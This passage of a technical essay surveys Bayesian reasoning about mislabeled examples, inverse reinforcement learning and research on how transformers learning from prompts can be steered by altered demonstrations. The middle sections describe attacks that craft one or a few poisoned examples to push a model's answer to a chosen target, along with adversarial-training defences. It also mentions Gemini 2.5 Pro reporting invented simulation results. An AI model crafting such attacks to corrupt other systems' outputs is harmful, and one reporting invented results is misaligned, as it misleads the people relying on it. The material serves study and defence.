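Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given evidence, lets a learner calculate whether an odd example is more likely to be a mistake or a sign of a rival rule. The learner starts with a prior for each rule, which is how probable the rule seemed before any examples. It multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability that a person with that rule in mind would have written these examples. Rescaling the results so they add up to 1 gives the posterior, the revised probability of each rule. If the assumptions behind the likelihood are right, no other way of weighing the examples does better on average, so the posterior is a standard for judging real systems.

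### The arithmetic of one flipped label

Take two yes-or-no rules, p and q, such as two ideas of which tenants' messages are urgent. They disagree on m of the examples, so m is the margin. Suppose the person wants p but mislabels each example independently with probability e, and that k of those m examples are mislabeled.

An example on which the rules agree has the same likelihood under both and cancels out. Where they disagree and the label fits p, the label has probability 1 − e if the person wants p and e if the person wants q, so it multiplies the odds in favour of p by (1−e)/e. A flipped label divides the odds by the same factor. With m − k labels on one side and k on the other,

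log-odds of p = prior log-odds + (m − 2k) · log((1−e)/e).

With eight separating examples, one of them flipped, an error rate of 10% and equal priors, the odds in favour of p are 9 to the power 6, or about 530,000 to 1. Without the flip, they would be 9 to the power 8, or about 43 million to 1. The flipped example cuts the odds by a factor of 81, but p is still almost certain.

| Separating examples (m) | Flipped (k) | Odds for the intended rule, e = 0.1 | Odds for the intended rule, e = 0.01 |
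|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 99 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 729 to 1 | about 970,000 to 1 |
| 8 | 1 | about 530,000 to 1 | about 940 billion to 1 |
| 8 | 4 | even | even |

With equal priors, the error rate changes how confident the learner is but not which rule it favors. The intended rule leads as long as fewer than half of the separating labels are flipped, the threshold Si and Zhang found for their spreadsheet system. An unequal prior moves the threshold. If p starts out 100 times as probable as q and three examples separate them, two flips at e = 0.1 still leave p ahead by 11 to 1, so an opponent has to flip all three. At e = 0.01 the same two flips bring the odds almost level, because a learner that assumes fewer errors gives each example more weight relative to its prior.

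A learner that assumes an error rate of exactly zero considers only rules in the version space, so a single example can eliminate a rule. In the set of eight with one flip, that eliminates both p and q and leaves only rules that fit every example, such as "p, except on this one input". This patched rule fits one more example than p, so the flipped example multiplies its odds against p by (1−e)/e, where e is the assumed error rate. If the patched rule was a thousand times less probable than p beforehand, p still leads by about 111 to 1 at e = 0.1. The two are about equally probable at e = 0.001, and the patched rule leads by about 10 to 1 at e = 0.0001.

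Each example counts for more when the output has many possible values. If there are a hundred possible answers and a slip is equally likely to produce any of the 99 wrong ones, an example will match the rival's answer by mistake with probability e/99. At e = 0.1, each separating example then carries a factor of 891 instead of 9. That helps when most of the examples are right, but at a margin of one it makes a false match very convincing. If slips usually come from copying the wrong column, they often match a rival's answer, and a learner given this information should use a factor closer to 9.

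The assumption that errors are independent matters even more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person misunderstood the task and labelled every example by the wrong rule. Eight labels that fit p could then come from someone who wants q but made that mistake, so the odds in favour of p can never exceed 99 to 1, even with a thousand examples. The figure of 530,000 to 1 applies only if errors are isolated slips.

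### When a learner should ignore an outlier

The error rate limits how much a yes-or-no label can count, but a numerical example has no such limit unless the learner assumes one. After the mistake, the manager's five replies had 4, 5, 5, 6 and 50 sentences. Suppose a Bayesian learner believes that reply lengths follow a normal distribution (bell curve) around a target, and has no prior preference among targets. Its best estimate of the target is the mean, 14. The normal distribution has such thin tails that a 50-sentence reply is almost impossible if the target is 5, so the learner raises its estimate to make that reply less improbable. *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression* (Gagnon, Desgagné and Bédard, 2016) describes the same effect when fitting a line, where the posterior settles between the conflicting sources and is wide enough to cover them all.

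Under a distribution with heavy tails, large deviations are rare but possible. One such distribution is the Cauchy. If the typical spread is one sentence, its probability density for a reply d sentences from the target is proportional to 1/(1 + d²). A reply's pull on the estimate is the slope of the logarithm of this density, 2d/(1 + d²). The pull is 1 for a reply one sentence from the target and about 0.04 for a reply 45 sentences away. Under the normal distribution the pull is d, so the same two replies have pulls of 1 and 45. With the Cauchy distribution, the most probable target for the manager's five replies is 5.01 sentences.

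In 1961, Bruno de Finetti described how a Bayesian could come to reject outliers, according to *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013), and Philip Dawid gave formal conditions in 1973. According to *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020), Dawid showed that when the spread is known and the outlier comes from a heavy-tailed distribution, the outlier's influence on the posterior disappears as it moves far away. Anthony O'Hagan generalized this work in 1979 with the concept of outlier-proneness. Later work distinguishes two degrees of protection, which *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) calls partial robustness, where a distant outlier keeps a limited but significant influence, and whole robustness, where its influence fades to nothing. Gagnon and colleagues proved whole robustness for regression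 with "super heavy-tailed" errors, whose distribution resembles the normal one except in the tails.

Rejecting an odd example depends on the other examples agreeing with each other. If the manager shows only two replies, of 5 and 50 sentences, the Cauchy learner has two equally good targets, one near each reply, and no grounds for choosing between them. The normal learner estimates 27.5 sentences, which is close to neither. The Cauchy learner at least represents the conflict correctly, and could prompt the manager to identify which reply was the mistake.

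### Why the teacher's purpose matters

A likelihood also includes an assumption about how the examples were chosen. Tenenbaum studied this in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* with a number game. Players see a few of the numbers up to 100 that a computer program accepts, then judge which others it would accept. After seeing only the number 16, the eight participants rated most numbers fairly similarly, with slightly higher ratings for numbers like 8 and 17. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they overwhelmingly accepted the powers of two and rejected everything else.

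All four numbers are also even, so the examples don't logically exclude "even numbers". Tenenbaum's explanation is the size principle. If the examples are random draws from the set of accepted numbers, a set h of size |h| gives n examples that all belong to it the likelihood

P(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ,

and a set that lacks any of the examples gets zero. There are 50 even numbers and six powers of two from 2 to 64. Four examples therefore favour the powers of two by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, whereas 16 alone favours them by only 8 to 1. It would be a strange coincidence for four random even numbers all to be powers of two.

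If the next example is 10, the probability of the powers of two drops to zero under this formula. A learner that allows for mistakes reacts less sharply. Suppose each example has probability e of being a stray number drawn from the whole range. At e = 0.1, the powers of two lead the even numbers by about 4,000 to 1 before the 10 appears and by 210 to 1 afterwards. At e = 0.001, the lead after the 10 is only about 2 to 1, and at e = 0.0001 the even numbers are ahead by 4 to 1. Whether the learner treats the 10 as an error or as evidence for a different rule depends on the error rate, which is not given in the five examples.

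The size principle holds only if the examples are a random sample of what the person wants. If the landlord marks three messages about leaks as urgent because they were at the top of the inbox, their similarity is little evidence about whether a gas smell is urgent too. Tenenbaum also tested a learner that ignores the size of a set and checks only whether the set contains all the examples. For that learner, 16, 8, 2 and 64 don't favor powers of two over even numbers. Its predictions accounted for 74% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 91% for the full Bayesian model, so the participants seem to have assumed random sampling, as their instructions implied.

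How much one example should count also depends on whether the learner assumes the teacher chose it to inform. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed, given that walking on the pavement is. A "literal" person just wants to get there, and when grass is allowed takes either route with equal probability. A "pedagogic" person wants to inform the robot, and when grass is allowed always walks on it. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that starts from even odds and assumes a literal person should put the probability that grass is allowed at one third. A robot that assumes a pedagogic person should put it at zero, because that person would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

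Milli and Dragan proved that when a person and a robot share a payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as the opposite mismatch, a pedagogic robot with a literal person. A pedagogic person chooses demonstrations that help a literal robot, so this pair does at least as well as a literal robot with a literal person. That pair in turn does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person, because the literal robot is by definition the best possible response to a literal person.

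Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 people, collected for an earlier study. The participants moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or penalised, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would watch them. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people playing for themselves than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even with the teaching group, the literal robot inferred the rules slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot, though not significantly so. One reason is that people don't all teach in the same way. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the teaching group. In a simulation of that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The drop was too small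 to explain the whole result, so people must also depart from the model in other ways.

People who write prompts probably vary at least as much, since some write each example carefully and others paste in whatever they have. A literal reading is the safer default when nobody knows which kind of person wrote the set. When the difference is known, a learner can use it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that first watches unguided demonstrations, then directs the person's attention to features they left unclear and requests new ones. The robot assumes a different pattern of reliability for each batch instead of pooling them.

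### Inferring a goal from a few actions

In these robot examples, a person shows what they want by acting. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from such actions to a reward function, a score for outcomes that would make the behaviour sensible. The usual likelihood, which Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use, is

P(action a in state s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

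where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the total reward that a person can expect after taking action a and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The rationality coefficient β describes how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain.

The coefficient β has the same role as the assumed error rate e. With two actions whose values differ by Δ, the worse one has probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). If a rival reward function reverses that difference, one action shifts the odds between the two functions by a factor of exp(βΔ), which corresponds to (1−e)/e in the earlier formula. With Δ = 2, that factor is about 7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 5. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) points out that, in the limit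 of perfect rationality, a demonstration implies a preference for the path shown over every alternative. In that limit, one poor action again rules out any reward function that rates it below an alternative.

Unlike a fixed error rate, this likelihood makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less probable than those that lose little, so one action with a large reward difference can outweigh many with small ones. If seven small choices each favour the intended reward function by 0.5, and one poor choice favours a rival by 5, the totals are 3.5 and 5. Together, the eight actions then favour the rival by about 4.5 to 1 at β = 1 and about 1,800 to 1 at β = 5, even though seven of them individually favour the intended function. For a robot watching a driver, the poor choice might be a single missed exit.

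Adding a small chance of a random action fixes this. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026), which infers the necessary order of steps from records of AI agents' work, adds a small share of uniform noise to the rational choice model to allow for what game theorists call a trembling hand. Without the noise, one step logged out of order would reduce the likelihood of the true ordering to zero. In the example with eight choices, if 5% of actions are random picks between the two options, the serious mistake can shift the odds by a factor of at most 39. At β = 5, the intended reward function then leads by about 150,000 to 1.

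*Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) goes further and lets the learner estimate how reliable each action is, using a separate coefficient between 0 and 1 for each one. The prior puts most coefficients close to 1 but has a long tail that permits a few near 0. The algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and estimating the reliabilities, gradually giving less weight to actions that fit the rewards badly. In simulated grids where 10% of the paths were anomalous, this method recovered the rewards more accurately than a standard Bayesian method and a version whose prior had short tails. It also did best on more than 3,000 taxi journeys from Shenzhen, where the anomalies were journeys with detours or no passenger.

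A learner shown thousands of journeys can tell which are odd by comparing them with the ordinary ones. Four or five demonstrations may be too few for that, and a learner that can discount any awkward action can also discount the only one that distinguishes two goals. It would then have only its prior to choose between them.

Experiments can help determine how high to set β for a handful of demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues simulated people at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and had their system learn from 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations while assuming each of the four levels in turn. With little data, the system did best when it assumed the person was less rational than they were. With more data, the correct value mattered more, but a slight underestimate still appeared safer than an overestimate. The advantage came from not reading too much into a few ordinary choices,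 since none of the sets contained a planted error.

When the demonstrations leave the goal open, a learner that keeps a full posterior can at least act cautiously. In another simulation by Bajgar and colleagues, the system saw a single path that didn't show whether an unfamiliar square was worth crossing. Using the average of its posterior, the system valued the shortcut through the square at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it took the shortcut. When it subtracted two standard deviations from the reward to allow for its uncertainty, the shortcut's value fell to 2.7 and the system took the detour.

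Researchers disagree about how much harm a slightly wrong model of the person does. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude from a mathematical analysis that very mild errors in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a similar result for continuous actions but consider it unlikely to arise in practice, because their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe. They also prove that if the probability of each action varies smoothly enough with the reward, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. That bound is an average over the sets of demonstrations a person might give,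 so it doesn't cover one particular set of four, and someone planting a bad example would deliberately choose the kind of change that Hong and colleagues consider unlikely.

### Do language models weigh examples this way?

In 2022, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues published an influential account of in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. In their account, the model uses the examples in the prompt to identify a hidden task, then continues as that task requires. The best evidence for this comes from transformers that researchers train for the purpose. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites several studies in which such networks approximate Bayesian inference in context.

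General-purpose language models fit the account less well. Shuffling independent examples can change their answers, which would never happen with an exact Bayesian learner. They also fail a test based on the martingale property, which requires that a learner's predictions not drift on average as it reads further examples sampled from those predictions. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that a 2024 experimental study found such violations and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that these failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model's probabilities can stay close to a Bayesian learner's when added up over a whole sequence. Closeness in total gives little assurance about how a model will treat five examples in one particular order.

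Filbry and colleagues tested how well models update stated probabilities. In one task, a model had to identify one of eight fictional proteins from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave the prior and the exact probabilities needed to interpret each result. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models ended up giving the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian learner did. With reasoning switched on, the three models that offered it came close to the exact answer. On a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and it reported invented results. Once it could run code, it matched the Bayesian learner.

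These are tests of calculation, because the prompt supplied every probability. A prompt with eight labelled messages doesn't include how often the landlord makes mistakes or why those eight were chosen, so the model has to make its own assumptions. We can use the log-odds formula to estimate those assumptions from the model's answers. Suppose a model sees eight separating examples with one flipped, considers the two rules equally likely beforehand, and answers in proportion to its posterior. If it follows the flipped example even 1% of the time, it is acting as though about 32% of labels were wrong.

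## How far can one example move a transformer that learns from its prompt?

A language model's answers reveal its assumptions only indirectly. Small transformers trained from scratch on one family of tasks, such as fitting linear rules, are easier to study because researchers know every kind of task the network has seen and can inspect its weights. For the simplest of these networks, a one-line formula gives the answer from the examples, and researchers can derive the breakdown point from it.

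### How attention combines the examples

A transformer turns each part of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. To update the query, an attention layer scores how well each example's vector matches the query's. It then computes a second vector, called the value, from each example, multiplies each value by a weight that depends on the score, and adds up the results. Training determines what counts as a match and what information the values carry.

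The standard version, softmax attention, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Theorists often use a simplification called linear attention because it is easier to analyse. It uses the scores themselves as weights, so the weights can be negative or very large and don't have to add up to 1.

### One step of gradient descent

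Suppose each example pairs an input x with a label y = w · x, where w is a hidden list of coefficients that changes from task to task. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, starts with a guess at w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the guess starts at zero and the error is the sum of (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² over the n examples, divided by 2n, then a single step of size η gives w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a query x is

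ŷ = (η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

A layer of linear attention computes the same sum if each example's score is xᵢ · x and its value is yᵢ. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) showed how to set the layer's weights so that the match is exact. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that a single layer of this kind can't do better than one such step. Training finds this solution too. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, build on an earlier proof that the trained layer predicts

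ŷ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢᵀWx),

where a learned matrix W takes the place of the step size.

The prediction in this formula is linear in the labels, so changing one label by δ changes the prediction by δ(xᵢᵀWx)/n, however large δ is. The factor xᵢᵀWx is the example's leverage, which depends on its input and the query but not on its label. Unless the leverage is exactly zero, changing a single label can move the prediction arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, the same as for the mean.

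Suppose four examples each pair the input 1 with the label 2, and the query and W are both 1. The answer is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. To change the answer to 10, an attacker needs the four labels to add up to 40. Three of them add up to 6, so changing the fourth to 34 is enough. Changing it to 3,994 instead makes the answer 1,000.

Anwar and colleagues proved that this works in general for a one-layer linear transformer that learns linear regression from random tasks, and that it works at every point during training. Their Theorem 4.1 has two parts, both of which let the attacker replace any one example:

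- If the new input is a fresh random draw from the same distribution as the others, some label forces the network to give whatever answer the attacker wants.
- If the new label is fixed at any value except zero, some input does the same.

Both parts hold with probability 1 over the random draws. In the four-example case, the attacker can keep the label at 2 and change the input to 17, since 17 × 2 is also 34. A check for strange labels alone would miss this change.

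To hit an exact target, the attacker has to know the query, the other examples and W. An accidental error can also move the answer by any amount. If someone types 2,000 instead of 2, the answer becomes 501.5.

An ordinary input has less effect on the answer when there are many dimensions and many examples. In the experiments by Anwar and colleagues, each input is a list of 20 random numbers and each prompt has 40 examples. The dot product of two such inputs is typically about 4.5 in size. If W leaves vectors unchanged, moving the answer by one unit takes a label change of about 40/4.5, or nine units. An input of ordinary length that points in the same direction as the query has a dot product of about 20 with it, so an attacker who can choose the input needs to change the label by only about two units.

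The training tasks contained no bad examples, so nothing in training discouraged this weakness. Anwar and colleagues attribute it to the algorithm, which predicts well on clean data but can't identify and remove outliers. They point out that ordinary least squares is also linear in the labels and has a similar problem. In the example with four inputs of 1, least squares also predicts 10 when one label is 34.

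### When the weights must add up to one

Softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the values. If a single layer averages labels of 1 for yes and 0 for no, flipping one label moves the average by exactly that example's weight, which is 0.25 when four examples are weighted equally. The weight limits how far a bounded label can move the average, but an unbounded label can still move it any distance, as with an ordinary mean.

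However, the weight itself is open to attack. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, give a simple bound. If one example's score exceeds all the others by at least Δ, its weight is at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)).

The table gives this weight for several score advantages. The figures are exact when the other examples all have the same score and minimums otherwise.

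| Score advantage | 4 examples | 8 examples | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 48% | 28% | 7% |
| 2 | 71% | 51% | 16% |
| 5 | 98% | 95% | 79% |

If one of four examples scores 5 higher than each of the others, it gets about 98% of the weight. An example gets more than half the weight, enough to outvote all the others on a yes-or-no question, once its score advantage exceeds the natural logarithm of n − 1, where n is the number of examples. That threshold is 1.1 for four examples and 3.7 for forty, so making the prompt ten times longer raises it by only 2.6. Someone who can rewrite an input to match the query closely may be able to gain that much.

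In a network with several layers, the difference between inputs and labels is less clear. The label becomes part of the vectors that later layers use to compute their scores, so it can affect weights as well as values.

Attention can also concentrate on a few examples when nobody has tampered with the prompt. Naim and colleagues trained transformers on polynomials with inputs between −1 and 1, then gave them ordinary examples and a query from a wider range. They measured the effective number of positions the query draws on, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared attention weights. In the first layer of the network trained on straight lines, this number fell to about 1.8 when the query's range was nine times as wide as in training. A network that relies on one or two positions has little protection if one of them contains a mistake. Flattening the attention weights, after training or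 throughout it, didn't restore accuracy on unfamiliar data.

Naim and colleagues also proved that the answer always stays within fixed limits if the network rescales its vectors to a set size just before reading out the answer, as standard transformers do. Such a network never breaks down in the classical sense, because bad examples can't push its answer arbitrarily far. Experiments therefore have to measure the damage against a stated target or tolerance.

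### Attacks on larger networks

Anwar and colleagues ran such experiments on transformers with softmax attention and the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained eight-layer networks from scratch on linear regression with 20 dimensions and 40 examples. Their attack had full access to the network's weights. It picked some of the examples at random and used gradient descent to search for replacement values that would bring the network's answer close to a target, the answer an unrelated linear rule would give for the same query.

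On average over 1,000 prompts and three training runs, altering one input out of 40 brought the answer very close to the target. Altering labels generally took several examples to do the same. The softmax calculation suggests one reason, which is that an altered input can increase its own weight. The attacker can also adjust 20 numbers in an input but only one in a label.

Longer prompts reduced the harm from a fixed number of bad examples but not from a fixed share, so one altered example in ten should do about as much harm as four in forty. This supports measuring robustness as a share of the sample, as the breakdown point does.

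Adding layers didn't consistently help, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, in both theory and experiments, in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*. They wanted to explain why larger GPT-2 models withstood more repetitions of a true but distracting sentence. In their mathematical model, a linear transformer classifies a query by which side of a boundary it lies on. Every example in the prompt is a copy of the same point, which is very close to the query but just across the boundary. Each copy has the correct label for its side, so the examples are atypical rather than corrupted. Because its training tasks resembled one another, the network also has prior knowledge and usually classifies the query correctly without any examples. A deeper network withstands more copies because it takes finer gradient steps,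 so the misleading examples interfere less with its prior knowledge.

The two results are compatible because the attacks differ. In the classification study, the attacker can only repeat a fixed, correct example, while Anwar and colleagues searched for the values that worked best against each network. Depth may help against the milder attack and make no difference against the stronger one. The networks and tasks also differ, so neither result shows what depth does in general.

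### Training against bad examples

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to answer correctly despite attacks, helped much more than depth. Anwar and colleagues attacked one or three examples per prompt during training and then tested the networks against larger attacks. Training on three altered examples gave significant protection against seven, or 17.5% of the prompt, especially when the training attacks altered inputs. Networks trained normally for 500,000 steps and then with attacks for 100,000 did about as well as networks trained with attacks from the start. Accuracy on clean prompts fell moderately after training against altered labels and hardly at all after training against altered inputs.

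This success is surprising because robust regression is difficult even when statisticians design the method by hand. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) describes a classical method that works when fewer than half the examples are bad and achieves the best possible rate of error, but is intractable to compute. A small transformer that learns a practical substitute from experience would be a real advance.

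But the tests show only that one kind of search failed to find a damaging change. Kumano (2026) notes in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that some neural network defences that take little compute looked strong until someone tried a better attack, though adversarial training is among the most reliable defences. Si and Zhang's wider searches also found successful edits to spreadsheet examples that narrower searches had missed.

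### Which algorithm do these networks learn?

If the transformers that match least squares on clean data also ran the same algorithm, attacks designed for either one should work on the other.

In the four-example prompt, changing one example to "17 gives 2" makes the one-step learner answer exactly 10, as the attacker intended. Least squares divides the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ, which is 40, by the sum of the squared inputs, which is 292, and answers about 0.14. That is far from both the correct answer of 2 and the attacker's target. An attack that misses its target therefore suggests that the victim uses a different algorithm from the one the attacker assumed.

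Anwar and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Attacks they calculated for one gradient step worked almost perfectly on one-layer linear transformers. The same attacks caused large errors in the GPT-2-style networks but missed their targets, whatever the depth. Attacks also transferred poorly between these networks and least squares. Transfer was worse for attacks designed against the transformers, which suggests that transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

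Naim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without an attacker. They trained a transformer on straight lines with coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested it on wider ranges. Its mean squared error rose from 0.000009 to 0.04 when the range doubled and to 27 when it was ten times as wide. Least squares remained exact because the examples had no noise and fully determined the line. When the researchers multiplied all the labels in a prompt by the same factor, the transformer's answers grew more slowly than the labels. This also happened in a network trained without the final rescaling step, so a cap on the output isn't the only cause. The muted response to large labels may also help explain why attacks that changed only the labels needed several examples.

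The breakdown point of least squares therefore can't be used as an estimate of a transformer's, even when their errors on clean data are identical. Transformers may also differ from one another. Anwar and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three-layer or six-layer networks but poorly between larger ones, even when these differed only in their random starting weights. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the larger networks learned different algorithms, since the networks could be running versions of the same algorithm with different settings. Either way, a robustness figure measured on one network may not apply to another.

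### When a network can tolerate many bad examples

Some small networks withstand far more than one bad example. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares a one-layer linear transformer with a one-layer version of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that adds a gate to control how much of each example gets through. Both networks sort inputs into two classes. Each input contains one pattern that determines its class and another that is irrelevant. Some examples also contain an outlier pattern, and their labels can be wrong in any way. In one illustration, every film review that mentions James Bond is labelled "positive", even if the film is boring.

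After training on prompts that contain such outliers, the linear transformer provably generalises to new tasks if fewer than half of the examples are outliers. This is consistent with the breakdown point of 1/n because labels here can only be +1 or −1 and the theorem limits the size of the outliers, so no example can contribute an enormous amount and the prediction works like a vote. The number of examples the guarantee requires grows in proportion to α/(0.5 − α)² as the share of outliers, α, approaches one half. Going from 40% to 45% outliers multiplies it by 4.5.

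For Mamba, the guarantee can hold even when nearly all the examples in a prompt are outliers. If test prompts are as long as training prompts, the guarantee requires a smaller share of outliers at test time than in training. Mamba's gate learns to give examples with the outlier pattern almost no weight, so the answer depends on the remaining ones. In simulations with 20 examples per prompt, Mamba was trained with 60% outliers, and its error stayed below 1% even when nearly 80% of the test examples were outliers. The linear transformer's error was large whenever more than half the examples were outliers.

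Mamba can pass the one-half mark because each outlier contains a recognisable pattern. New outliers at test time must contain a suitable mixture of the patterns from training. The network therefore has prior information about which examples to discount, which Davies and Gather's proof of the one-half ceiling doesn't allow for. An ordinary labelling mistake, such as "Hopper" in place of "Grace", has no such pattern, so a gate of this kind would let it through.

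The gate also has a weakness, because it favours the examples closest to the query. The lower bound on the weight of a clean example halves with each step further away. If the actual weights also halve, the last example has about as much weight as all the earlier ones combined, so an unmarked mistake in that position could do great harm. Li, Lu and colleagues found that position had a milder effect on real film reviews, using prompts of eight examples, 75% of which contained the phrase "James Bond". Mamba's accuracy was 74.1% when the outliers were furthest from the query and 72.0% when they were closest. The linear transformer scored about 70% in both cases, so Mamba's advantage on real text was only two to four percentage points. With eight examples, a share of outliers much above 75% would leave no more than one clean example.

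### Resisting wrong labels without a warning sign

Transformers can sometimes resist wrong labels that have no such mark. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on arithmetic that wraps around after 28, like a clock with 29 hours. Each task has a hidden rule z = ax + by, and the network has to work out z for a new pair (x, y) from up to 32 examples. On long prompts, a four-layer network still did well when about 40% of the labels were wrong, and a single wrong label had no effect on it. Wrong labels easily misled a two-layer network.

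The two-layer network uses an example whose inputs are proportional to the query's and scales that example's label by the same factor. If the query is (3, 6) and one of the examples is (1, 2), it triples that example's label. Its answer may then depend on a single label, so an error of 1 in the label becomes an error of 3 in the answer. The four-layer network also does this when it has few examples, but when it has more, it combines many of them, so the good examples can outweigh the bad ones.

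The task also makes errors easy to resist. Two rules give the same answer on only 1 in 29 possible inputs, so with 32 examples, the margin between the intended rule and a typical rival is about 31. By the 2k + 1 rule, a learner that picks the better-fitting of the two could withstand 15 wrong labels, even if an opponent chose them. Random errors are even easier to resist because they rarely fit the same rival rule. Resisting 13 wrong labels out of 32 is therefore an achievement for a small network, but less than the examples allow. A prompt with three to eight examples has much less redundancy, and the four-layer network was robust only on longer prompts.

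For numerical labels, the type of error matters a great deal. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained 12-layer transformers on linear rules in 20 dimensions, added errors to the labels at test time, and estimated how large the errors could be before performance became noticeably worse than with clean labels. For normally distributed errors, the threshold was a standard deviation of 0.45, about a tenth of the size of a typical label. The transformers handled such errors better than simple alternatives did. Least squares did especially badly when the number of examples was close to 20, the number of unknown coefficients, while the transformers kept improving. This is further evidence that the transformers don't run plain least squares.

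But they did poorly with "salt and pepper" errors, which leave most labels alone and replace the error on a few with one of two fixed values. The threshold for these was 0.22, which by Cheng and colleagues' formula corresponds to errors in about 2.4% of the labels, or two or three in a prompt of 100. So a network that copes with small errors in every label may still fail when a few labels are wrong and the rest are right, which is how people's mistakes in short prompts often look. Training on noisy labels made the networks more robust to large normally distributed errors. The larger networks lost little accuracy on clean prompts as a result, but the smallest lost noticeably more.

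### Robustness to other kinds of change

Two theoretical papers from 2026 also describe transformers as robust in-context learners, but in both the demonstrations are correct and something else changes.

In Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, the change is in the distribution of tasks. The network learns from tasks whose coefficients come from one distribution, and an opponent then shifts the distribution of test tasks by up to a distance ρ. Each prompt still contains examples of the task at hand, with only ordinary noise. The paper's bound on the worst-case error is the error without a shift plus terms proportional to

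ρ√(d/m) and ρ²/√N,

and a small remainder, where d is the number of coefficients, m is the dimension of each attention head (a measure of the network's capacity) and N is the number of examples. From this the paper derives that the tolerable shift grows with the square root of m, so quadrupling the capacity doubles it. The number of extra examples needed grows with ρ², so a shift twice as large calls for four times as many. More examples don't reduce the ρ√(d/m) term, though, so they can't fully replace capacity.

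In simulations, the tolerable shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. Tests on 21 pretrained language models with up to 7 billion parameters agreed only broadly with the theory. The theory assumes that a single linear attention layer performs ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large coefficients. Ridge regression inverts a matrix built from the examples, whereas the trained layer multiplies by a fixed matrix W. The two agree closely only when there are many examples, so the result is a weak guide to prompts with five examples. Both methods are linear in the labels, so a larger network of this kind is no safer against one extreme label.

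Kumano studies a network that sees clean demonstrations of two classes of points, after which an opponent moves the query by up to a fixed distance to get it misclassified. To come equally close to the best possible error, ordinary prediction needs one demonstration, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Robust prediction therefore needs about ten times as many demonstrations in 10,000 dimensions as in 100.

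Adversarial training can also make a transformer more robust. For independent features, the best ordinary classifier weights each one by its average strength divided by its variance, so it relies heavily on weak but very consistent features. A feature with strength 0.1 and variance 0.01 gets a weight of 10, while one with strength 1 and variance 1 gets a weight of 1. An attacker can cancel the weak feature with a small shift. The best robust classifier adds a constant to each variance before dividing. If the constant is 1, the weak feature's weight falls to about 0.1 and the strong one's to 0.5. Kumano proved that a deep enough linear transformer approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks if its training includes attacks on the query. Ordinary training can't achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, unless a single gradient step already points in the right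 direction.

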